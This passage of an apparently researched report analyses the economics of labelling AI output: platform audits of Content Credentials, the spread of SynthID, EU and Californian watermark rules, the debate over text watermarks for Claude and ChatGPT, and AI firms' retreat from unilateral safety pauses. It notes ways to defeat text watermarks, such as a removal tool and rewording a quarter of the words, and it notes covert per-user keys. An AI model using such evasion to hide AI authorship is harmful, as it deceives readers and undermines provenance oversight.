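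Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest why large companies marked their pictures voluntarily. Many also run a social network, search engine or design platform, and may want to keep AI pictures from polluting it. They may also want to avoid training new models on AI output, which can make the models worse. These companies therefore benefit somewhat from their own marks even if customers pay nothing extra for them, whereas a small app has much less to gain.

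Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems put one on their images, and five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. A company can charge for removing a label only if customers dislike it, so these subscriptions are evidence that an "AI-made" label can make a product less valuable to buyers.

### Platforms that lose or ignore the marks

Marking AI output does little to inform viewers if the platform where they see it removes the mark. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight large platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "Altered or synthetic content", in a description they had to click to open.

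The test used a single video, so it cannot show how often each platform labels AI content. But several of the platforms belonged to companies on C2PA's steering committee, so the result is harder to attribute to ignorance of the standard. The Washington Post also found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, so one company's output could be marked or unmarked depending on how a customer accessed the model.

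Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger audit the same month. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Indicator reports that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator made more than 200 new images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14% (15 of 105).

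Much of the remaining failure came from incompatible formats, according to an analysis of the March audit by IPTC, the standards body for news media. Some generators wrote the information in a place where some platforms did not look:

| Tool | How it records AI use | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA, simpler version | Labelled | Labelled | Apparently not read |
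| Google | C2PA, more complex version | Labelled | Missed | Apparently not read |
| Meta AI | Ordinary photo metadata | Missed | Labelled | Labelled in some cases |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three companies' tools, so both scored 67%. IPTC recommends that every generator use both formats. That would be an easy fix, and it shows why the benefit of a shared standard (*k* in the developer's formula) depends on companies using it in the same way.

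The missing-mark formula shows roughly how much these differences matter to a reader. If the share of AI-made content is still 40%, coverage is a generous 95%, and *d* is each platform's labelling rate in March, an unlabelled item on LinkedIn has about a 20% chance of being AI-made. On Instagram the chance is about 37%, barely below the overall 40%, so a missing label gives the reader almost no information. This assumes the platforms treat other companies' marks as they treated those of the three companies in the audit.

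### More companies adopt the same watermark

A watermark can survive an upload that strips metadata. Google DeepMind first used its SynthID watermark on Google's own products, but several other companies have now adopted it. OpenAI added it to images from ChatGPT and its developer service in May 2026, and to some audio in July. Google had meanwhile begun using C2PA metadata, OpenAI's existing method, more widely. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced this metadata for images from Google's Nano Banana Pro model, which goes beyond what Rijsbosch and colleagues had found in Gemini.

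OpenAI and Google are competitors, but both benefit if a single detector can read their marks. At first OpenAI's public checker covered only OpenAI's content, so a journalist with a suspicious picture would have had to try each company's tool in turn. On 7 October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public website that checks for marks from Google and its partners. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists those partners as OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow. The site accepts images, video and audio.

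Apple began adding the SynthID watermark with iOS 27.2, its autumn 2026 iPhone software. Pixel Magazine's *iOS 27.2 marca fotos editadas por IA com marca‑de‑água invisível* (2026) reports that the watermark goes on pictures from Apple's two image generators and on photographs edited with certain AI tools, including Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects. Because iPhones are so common, this could add a great many marked pictures. But WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) reports that the iPhone has no function for reading the watermark.

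Apple's approach also changes what a watermark means, because a holiday photograph with a stranger removed from the background now carries the same kind of watermark as a picture generated entirely by AI. Google's detector can help. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that it can show which parts of a partly edited picture carry the watermark. A platform that replaced this detail with a single "AI" label would mislead its users about the holiday photograph.

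Google says that more than 180 billion pieces of content carry SynthID (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). Nobody can calculate from this figure what share of AI content is marked without knowing how much is unmarked. The share would be 90% if there were 20 billion unmarked pieces, but 50% if there were 180 billion.

Detectors were still unreliable or missing at many companies in August 2026. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers of AI images, video or audio, just after laws in California and the EU had begun to require detection. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own tool. The remaining five had failed either to mark some pictures, which lowers *c* in the formula, or to recognise their own marks, which lowers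 *d*. In both cases, the picture looks unmarked to a reader.

### What C2PA membership shows

TikTok, already a member of C2PA, joined its steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) said TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. TikTok (2025) had reported 1.3 billion videos the previous November. Both totals include labels added by creators, so they do not show how well TikTok reads other companies' marks. Its score of about a third in the March audit is a better guide, although the audit took place before TikTok joined the committee.

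A company with a seat on the committee can influence the standard, but its products do not have to follow it. Meta already had a seat when the March audit found that its AI tool was not attaching Content Credentials and that Instagram was missing most AI content. OpenAI's completion of C2PA's conformance programme in 2026 is stronger evidence of adoption.

Apple has moved away from C2PA for its cameras. In September 2026 it introduced Reference Image, an optional iPhone camera mode that certifies a photograph as a true record of what the sensor captured (Apple, 2026). Apple objects that systems based on C2PA attach their record after the picture is taken, so a failure anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt the result without the viewer noticing. It also warns that such records can reveal the identity of a photographer working in a dangerous place.

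Apple's method has its own weaknesses. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that the camera signs the data at the sensor and Apple's cloud service turns it into a finished picture with Apple's signature. Developers objected that somebody could photograph a fake on a screen, and that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. A second system also creates more work for platforms, which have struggled to read even one standard consistently.

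### Models that anyone can download

The companies that have adopted SynthID mostly run their generators on their own servers, where they can mark a picture before the user receives it. A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives up this control, because people who run the model on their own machines can skip the marking step.

The developer can make marking the default, or train the model so that its pictures contain a watermark without a separate step. Meta has worked with other researchers on the second approach. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that it would require anyone who wants unmarked pictures to remove the watermark deliberately, whereas many apps now lack one because nobody added it. This could raise coverage considerably among small companies and hobbyists who have no reason to remove the watermark. It would do less to stop a determined forger, who can change the model.

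Websites that distribute models could enforce marking. Hugging Face, for example, could require a mark on every picture people make on its site, where Rijsbosch and colleagues found marks in only two of ten systems. But it could not control a model after someone downloaded it.

Running a good model at home no longer requires special equipment. In October 2026 Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model that needs only 8 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026) reports that the model came close to proprietary models in the company's own tests. Forgers therefore lose little quality by avoiding the large companies' marked generators.

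A missing mark should reassure a reader less when somebody has more to gain from deceiving them. An illustration on a recipe website probably came from whichever tool was most convenient, so the average share of AI images that carry marks is a fair guide to whether it would be marked if it were AI-made. But someone faking a picture of a politician taking a bribe may deliberately choose a generator that doesn't add marks. If only 10% of AI-made pictures of that kind came from generators that do, a missing mark would lower the chance that the picture was AI-made from 40% to just 38%.

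A mark that proves a photograph is genuine avoids this problem, because it does not need forgers to cooperate. If a news agency signed every picture its photographers took, an editor could be suspicious of an unsigned picture under the agency's name, even if most cameras signed nothing. Editors cannot yet apply the same test to pictures from the public, because Apple's camera mode is optional and, as gen-ai.news notes, photographers tend not to use provenance tools that require an extra step.

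## Legal backing and the text watermarks of 2026

A law can bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary scheme, as long as they sell openly. Even if labels stay voluntary, the prospect of a law can lead firms to adopt them.

### Labels that forestall a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000, in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, citizens who want stricter rules have to pay to organise and lobby for them. Companies can make that effort pointless by doing part of what the law would demand.

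Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, and lobbying for it would cost 4. If companies voluntarily provide 6 of the 10, the law would add only 4, so the public would gain nothing by lobbying. It ends up with 6 either way, because the law's 10 would be reduced by the 4 spent on lobbying. But companies have no reason to provide more than 6. If lobbying cost only 1, companies would have to provide 9 to keep the public from seeking the law.

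Maxwell and colleagues tested whether firms cut toxic emissions to prevent a law, using data from American states around 1990. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that emissions fell faster in states with higher membership. The members may also have put pressure on firms directly, so the result does not prove that firms were trying to prevent a law.

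The Comics Code and the video game ratings both followed Senate hearings, which fits the model. The 2023 White House commitments fit it too, since AI companies made them while Congress was discussing regulation. The companies promised to mark images and sound, but not text. Text is harder to mark reliably, and OpenAI also had reason to think marking it would drive users away.

### What a mandate changes

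A mandate makes labelling more attractive to a developer, whatever its rivals do, because a firm that doesn't label risks a fine. The same risk pushes rivals to label, which reduces the business they can take from a labelled firm.

Suppose users dislike the mark, so that *v* = −2, with the earlier values for the cost (*c* = 1), the business lost to unlabelled rivals (*L* = 5) and the benefit of a shared standard (*k* = 2). A developer is then 8 worse off if it labels alone and 1 worse off if all its rivals label too. The expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it) therefore has to exceed 8 to get the first developer to label, but once every developer labels, an expected fine above 1 is enough to keep them doing so.

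If users were indifferent to the mark (*v* = 0), each developer's payoff would be 1 higher if every developer kept the label than if that developer alone dropped it. The label could then stay in use even if the law that created it were repealed.

All of this depends on the law applying to the rivals that users would switch to. If users can move to a foreign service that ignores the law, or run an open-weight model at home, part of *L* remains.

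### Two privacy signals

The browser settings Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control show how much difference legal backing can make. They work in almost the same way. The browser adds a short line to each request for a web page, and the website decides how to respond.

Do Not Track came first. FTC staff backed the idea in 2010, Firefox added the setting in 2011, and the other major browsers soon followed. In February 2012 an alliance of advertising companies promised at a White House event to honour the setting, but the two sides never agreed on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, advertisers objected that it no longer reflected a user's choice.

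The default mattered so much because the promise to honour the signal was affordable only while few people used the setting. In a hypothetical case where tracking doubles what a website earns from showing ads to a visitor, and 10% of visitors send the signal, honouring it costs the site 5% of its ad revenue. If a default setting raises the share of visitors to 50%, the loss rises to 25%, while a rival that ignores the signal loses nothing.

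The alliance left the negotiations in 2013, and the group writing the standard closed in 2019 after too few websites had adopted it. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, and Firefox dropped it in 2025. A California law passed in 2013 only required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal.

Browser makers, publishers and privacy groups launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020. By then California residents had a legal right to stop companies selling their personal data, and the state's rules required companies to treat a browser signal as a valid request. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. California has since ordered browser makers to offer such a setting from 2027.

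The comparison is imperfect because Global Privacy Control is a narrower request. It covers only the sale and sharing of data, so a site can still track visitors for its own purposes. Some companies were also slow to comply, and the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025 over similar failures. Still, ignoring the newer signal can lead to a financial penalty, which ignoring the older one never did.

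Compliance with Global Privacy Control is also easy to check. Anyone can switch it on and watch what data a website sends to advertisers. A law on text watermarks is harder to enforce, because only someone with the developer's detector can tell whether the watermark is there.

### The watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI had a working text watermark well before any law required one. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that the company had spent about two years debating whether to release it. According to internal documents cited by the newspaper, the method was 99.9% accurate when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

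The newspaper also described two surveys. In one, which OpenAI commissioned in 2023, people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not.

OpenAI confirmed the watermark's existence in a blog post update but did not publish the surveys, so outsiders cannot check the questions or the samples. Publicly, OpenAI gave other reasons, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) lists three of them: the watermark was easy to remove, even a low error rate would wrongly flag a lot of text at ChatGPT's scale, and the burden would fall more heavily on people who rely on AI to write in a second language.

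The survey is the most direct evidence that an AI developer feared losing users over a label, but "use it less" could mean anything from a small cut to quitting. If 30% of users cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by 6%. If those users all left, it would fall by 30%. People also tend to exaggerate in surveys, as the coffee buyers did.

The question also combined two objections. Some of these users may have disliked any watermark, while others may have objected only to having one when users of another chatbot did not. A law covering every chatbot would remove the second objection. To find out how many people held it, OpenAI would also have had to ask what they would do if every rival watermarked its text.

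### Article 50 and the EU transparency code

Marking AI output is no longer voluntary in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Organisations that use those systems to publish content have separate duties to disclose it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*).

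Systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, traces this four-month grace period to the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU technology law. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, providers that fail to mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

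For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. If the chance of paying it were 20%, the expected fine would be €60 million. The developer would gain by ignoring the law only if marking cost it more than that in lost profit and expenses.

The EU transparency code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a company that signs can rely on the code's measures to show that it meets Article 50, and enforcement will focus on whether it follows the code. A company that prefers its own method has to prove that the method is adequate, and different national authorities will assess it separately. Signing therefore has value that does not depend on customers, because it saves legal work and makes the outcome more predictable.

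AI providers also helped draft the code, alongside academics, civil society groups and others. Its exemption for text under 200 tokens came out of discussions with major providers, according to Kalina Bontcheva, a professor at the University of Sheffield who co-chaired the drafting. The exemption has a technical justification, but it frees developers from marking many of their chatbots' everyday answers.

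By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section for organisations that publish AI content, so 56 had signed both. The total is a poor measure of coverage, because seven local offices of the advertising agency McCann count as seven signatories, and the list also includes Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites.

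Among the large developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral signed the section on marking. So did Black Forest Labs, whose open-weight image models people can run at home. Amazon, Apple, xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Article 50 still applies to them if they offer generative AI in the EU, and some of them already mark pictures.

### The reaction to Claude's watermark

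Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. Google had been marking text from its Gemini apps since 2024, and OpenAI told users that month that it planned to extend its marks to text, as the Australian magazine Information Age reported. Anthropic's announcement drew by far the most anger.

Nemecek and colleagues sort the users' complaints into four claims. Users said that the watermark made Claude's output worse, especially its code, and that it secretly identified them. Some said it was too easy to remove to be useful, while others said it could not be removed. The last two claims contradict each other, and research on similar watermarks supports neither. Such watermarks tend to survive light editing but not a thorough rewrite.

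A free tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the software site GitHub within a week. Its makers had published no evidence that it worked.

Experts sided with Anthropic on quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv report in which Bontcheva said that watermarking harms only very short texts, which the code exempts. Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa agreed. Both had co-chaired the drafting of the code, so they were defending their own work.

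Nemecek and colleagues provide more independent evidence. They could not switch off Claude's watermark for comparison, so they tested Google's SynthID-Text, the published version of the same method, on two open-weight models. Each model answered 500 questions once with the watermark and twice without it. The two runs without the watermark used different random starting points, to show how much ordinary runs differ.

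The watermark changed the prose no more than a new starting point did. Another AI model compared marked and unmarked answers, with no labels to identify them, and rated most pairs as ties. Overall, marked answers won 50.1% of comparisons on one model and 51.5% on the other.

The researchers also gave the models 364 programming problems:

| Share of programs that passed their tests | Watermarked | Unmarked |
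|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 60.7% | 63.8% |

The difference on Gemma was not statistically significant, but the loss of about 3 percentage points on Llama was, so users had some reason to worry about code. Both models are much smaller than Claude, and Anthropic may use different settings. The company says it omits the watermark where only one word or symbol would be correct, which should limit any damage to code.

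The same caution makes watermarked code hard to detect. In the experiment, the detector's results on programs were little better than guessing. Nemecek and colleagues note that the burden of marking code may therefore fall mainly on the provider, which has a legal duty to make its output detectable.

### Could a watermark identify its user?

Anthropic says neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that reveals a user, an organisation or a conversation. OpenAI says its detector reports only whether it found a watermark.

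Outsiders cannot confirm either company's account. Nemecek and colleagues describe how a provider could identify customers without adding anything to the text. The provider would give each customer a different secret key, then try all the keys on a suspicious passage to see which one matched. Text from such a system would look exactly like text from a system with one key for everyone. Other methods can hide a short message, such as an account number, in the choice of words.

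There is no evidence that either company does this. But the privacy of a watermark is another hidden quality, and only an auditor who could inspect how the company assigns its keys could settle the question. Nemecek and colleagues note that no accredited body exists to do such audits. They also want companies to release matching samples of marked and unmarked text and disclose their watermark settings, which would settle the argument about text quality without exposing the keys.

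An audit of the watermark keys would not satisfy users who mainly want to hide their AI use from clients or teachers, because the law is meant to tell readers that AI was used.

### OpenAI marks text in the EU

OpenAI announced its own approach on 5 October. In OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, the company describes text watermarks as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives the details, which differ sharply from Anthropic's plan:

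| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and coding tool in the EU | Marked by default | Marked by default for eligible users, from October |
| Chatbot and coding tool elsewhere | Marked by default | Unmarked by default |
| Other companies' software built on the models | Marked by default, worldwide | Marked only if the customer opts in |
| Access to the text detector | Approved organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

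OpenAI wrote that limiting the default to the EU gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". It kept its detector off the public web because the tool can miss watermarks and raise false alarms.

In its published figures, a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked passages by mistake found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those with 400 tokens. The detector did much worse on mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

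Suppose a psychology teacher has 100 answers of about 150 words, 20 of them from a watermarked ChatGPT. The detector would flag 16 of the 20, plus about one answer that a student wrote alone. If the 20 students changed enough words to cut the detection rate to 17%, it would flag only three or four of their answers and still raise about one false alarm, so about a fifth of the teacher's accusations would be wrong. These errors make OpenAI's caution about a public detector easier to understand, but that caution also means that most readers in the EU cannot use the watermark the law gave them.

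At the same false-alarm rate, Nemecek and colleagues got lower figures for SynthID-Text: 39% at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. The models, texts and detectors all differed, so these figures do not show that OpenAI's method is better. OpenAI says its method, textGrain, matched or beat the others it tried, including SynthID, but gives no numbers for the comparison.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give a mathematical reason to expect trouble detecting the watermark in edited text. In some older methods, the secret key fully determines each word, so the same prompt can keep producing the same answer. TextGrain leaves part of the choice to chance, which gives users more varied answers but weakens the pattern that the detector looks for.

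They consider a text of *n* tokens. After editing, a share of roughly *n*^−*p* of the tokens still carries the watermark, and the probability that the model picks anything other than its favourite word is roughly *n*^−*q*. Larger values of *p* mean heavier editing, and larger values of *q* mean more predictable text. As texts get longer, a detector can succeed only if

- *p* + *q* < 1/2 for the basic version of textGrain
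- 2*p* + *q* < 1 for two older methods.

If *p* and *q* are both 0.3, the first sum is 0.6, which is too high for textGrain to be detectable, while the second is 0.9, which is low enough for the older watermarks to be detectable. In a 10,000-token text, these values mean that about 6% of the tokens still carry the watermark and the model gives its top choice for each word a probability of about 94%.

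The result describes what happens as texts grow without limit, so it can't be used to predict the detection rate for a one-page letter. It is also compatible with OpenAI's good results on unedited text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that a different design could keep some randomness without the same loss. OpenAI plans to open-source its method, so other researchers may be able to improve it.

### How much of the marking goes beyond the law

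Marking ChatGPT's text for users in the EU is legal compliance. Anthropic appears to go further than the law requires when it marks Claude's text for a user in Ohio. The company says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and will keep looking at other approaches.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, found this puzzling, because the watermark acts while the model is writing and does not require a separate model for Europe. A reader suggested that the reason is legal, since the AI Act can also apply to companies outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output. If an American writes a report with Claude and sends it to Paris, the text may fall under the Act, and Anthropic cannot tell in advance where a text will end up.

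Watermarking therefore goes most clearly beyond the law when people outside the EU generate text for readers outside the EU. Anthropic may also be exceeding its legal duty when it marks text for companies that build their own products on Claude. Article 50 places the duty on the provider of the finished AI system, which is often the customer. Anthropic, which signed the code as a provider of both models and systems, marks the text anyway, while OpenAI leaves these customers to decide how watermarks fit "their transparency obligations".

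OpenAI's choice is what the developer's formula predicts. Within the EU, the law also requires rivals to mark their text, so a watermark gives users less reason to leave. Elsewhere, users could switch to a rival that doesn't mark its text, as the 2023 survey suggested, and OpenAI's choice avoids that risk. OpenAI has not said that this was its reason.

Manufacturers adopted Energy Star across their whole range partly because making a second version would have been expensive. OpenAI can use a setting to offer both marked and unmarked text, so a European rule has less effect on its products in the rest of the world. Anthropic's worldwide watermark would be stronger evidence of a unilateral commitment if the company kept it after finding a reliable way to limit it to Europe.

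### Whether Claude lost customers

Dozens of people wrote on X within days of the announcement that they had cancelled Claude because of the watermark, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Business Insider spoke to four of them.

One was Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and had been paying for a plan that starts at $100 a month. He worried that a watermark could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict AI rules, even if he had used Claude only to translate his own words or check his spelling. He was moving to other tools, including Grok. Grok's maker, xAI, has not signed the EU code but has to follow Article 50 in Europe, so users there who switch to Grok because of watermarks may not avoid marks for long.

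Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not increased since the announcement. That is the best available figure, but it comes from the company and covers less than a week. Customers with months left on a subscription might leave later, and others might stay but use it less. Dozens of angry posts are also very few for a company that already had 300,000 business customers in September 2025.

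Google's experience suggests that publicity matters. Gemini's text had carried a watermark for almost two years without a comparable protest, even though Gemini was the main assistant of a quarter of the American users in Zou's June 2026 survey. But many people use Gemini because it comes with other Google products, so they may tolerate more. Others probably never heard about the watermark.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer a better test. Both companies now mark their chatbots' text in the EU, but in the United States only Claude's text carries a watermark by default. If users leave Claude to avoid the watermark, its market share should do worse in the United States than in the EU. Suppose its share fell by 3 percentage points in the United States and 1 point in the EU after OpenAI began marking text in the EU. The extra 2 points would be a rough estimate of the share Claude lost to an unmarked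 rival.

Nobody has published such a comparison. It would need usage figures from before August and after October, and it could mislead if, for example, one company cut its prices only in America. The evidence so far shows a loud protest and no measured loss, but it does not rule out a small loss.

### The December deadline

The grace period ended on 2 December. The code exempts short text, so Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, overstated the result in a 1 December headline telling French readers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to sign everything they produced.

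Anthropic's list of marked models now includes older ones such as Claude Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5. On six of the older models, the settings that control the randomness of word choices can make marking unreliable. Users of the Claude app do not normally change these settings, but companies that build software on Claude often do.

OpenAI had planned to start marking ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks of its October announcement, well before the deadline. Most outsiders cannot check whether it did, because they cannot use its detector. Regulators can apply for access to Anthropic's detector, but they would still be judging the company with a tool it built and calibrated.

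No fines were publicly known by 5 December. Three days is too short for an investigation, so the absence of fines doesn't show that companies have complied or that the authorities are lenient. The first useful evidence would be a test of text from many providers, including some that did not sign the code.

### China and California

China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-made content, including text, and to add hidden information to the files. Online platforms must check for that information and warn their users. The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels or providing tools to do so, whereas the tool for removing Claude's watermark was popular on GitHub.

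A Chinese service may give a user content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. The record makes misuse easier to trace, but it also creates the link between a person and a text that Claude's critics feared.

Some Claude users talked of moving to Chinese models to escape the watermark. But those who used a Chinese company's app in China would find more labelling. Only those who ran an open-weight Chinese model themselves could avoid marks altogether.

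The United States has no federal marking rule, as the think tank CEPA notes, but several states have acted. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It requires developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, in California or elsewhere, to put hidden marks in images, video and sound and to offer a free public detector. A violation can cost $5,000 a day.

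The law also addresses one reason marks disappeared from apps that other companies built on a developer's model. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the marking must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

The California law requires OpenAI to mark the pictures that ChatGPT makes for a user in Los Angeles. It does not cover text, so OpenAI can leave ChatGPT's writing unmarked.

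## Safety promises that buyers cannot see

Customers cannot check whether a developer keeps its promise to test a model before release, hold it back or train the next one more slowly, whereas outsiders with the right detector can test a picture or a text for a mark.

### Why waiting is harder to sustain than marking

Adding a watermark barely delays a model's release, but holding the model back for two months gives rivals that time to win its customers. For such a delay, *c* and *L* in the developer's formula are both large, while *v* is close to zero.

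Most of the benefit of waiting also goes to other people. Suppose five developers compete, and one that waits a month alone loses $1 billion of business. Each developer's wait prevents $3 billion of expected harm to the world, but any one developer would have suffered only 2% of that harm, or $60 million. A developer that waits alone is therefore $940 million worse off.

If all five wait, nobody falls behind, and the month costs each of them only $200 million. Each avoids $300 million of expected harm, so all five are better off than if none had waited. But a developer that expects the other four to wait can save $200 million by carrying on, which adds only $60 million to its own expected harm. It would probably win some of their customers too.

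### Anthropic's promise to pause

The main promises of this kind are in companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Rost considers such voluntary commitments the weakest of six institutional designs for governing AI, but points out that they are the ones in use for the most capable systems.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise was unilateral, meaning it did not depend on what rivals did.

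Anthropic adjusted some details before it gave up the promise. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it decided that the security standard for its third level need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger at that level came from users getting around a model's safeguards.

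Anthropic removed the promise to pause from version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

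Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its current protections against its models helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter. For example, it recommends that developers whose models could automate AI research be able to protect those models even from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

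The company must now also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and publicly grade itself on a list of safety goals, though it describes these as "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it added that it might still pause in situations its policy does not list.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In its defence, Anthropic says that it had always called the policy a living document and that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause alone. The promise therefore ended before anyone could see whether the company would keep it in that situation.

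The old promise still had lasting effects. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The promise therefore helped shape laws that apply to Anthropic's competitors, even though Anthropic would not keep it on its own.

### What a rival's release can change

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all leave themselves some room to do less if their rivals do less:

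| Company | Framework | What rivals' conduct can affect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Whether it goes ahead when risk across the industry is high | Public comparison with rivals; approval by its board and trust in major cases |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires of itself | Four conditions |
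| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | Whether it adopts the framework's measures | No specific list |

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective".

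Google DeepMind describes some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company took them. It adds that its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI's clause applies when a competitor releases a dangerous product, but Google DeepMind's could apply if competitors never commit to similar measures.

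Anthropic's clause covers marginal risk, its term for the risk its own models add to the risk from everyone else's. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about rivals' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

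Judging each model only by the risk it adds can make a large danger look small. If five developers each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, each can truthfully call its own addition small, but together they add about 1 percentage point. Each can also argue that holding back would achieve little while the other four release their models.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival keeps its safeguards from falling to the rival's level, but still allows a large reduction. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 on some scale and a careless rival's scored 40, OpenAI could drop to 45 and remain more protective. The requirement to avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk might prevent that drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether the increase would be meaningful.

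The EU has begun to limit these clauses. In July 2026 its AI Office met companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which is separate from the transparency code. Uuk reports that, in the Office's view, companies could invoke marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with proper evidence and procedures. This makes it harder for a company to use a competitor's ordinary launch as an excuse. But a position stated at a meeting is weaker than a ruling, and nobody will know what counts as exceptional until a company tries to invoke such a clause.

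### A threshold that became a condition of release

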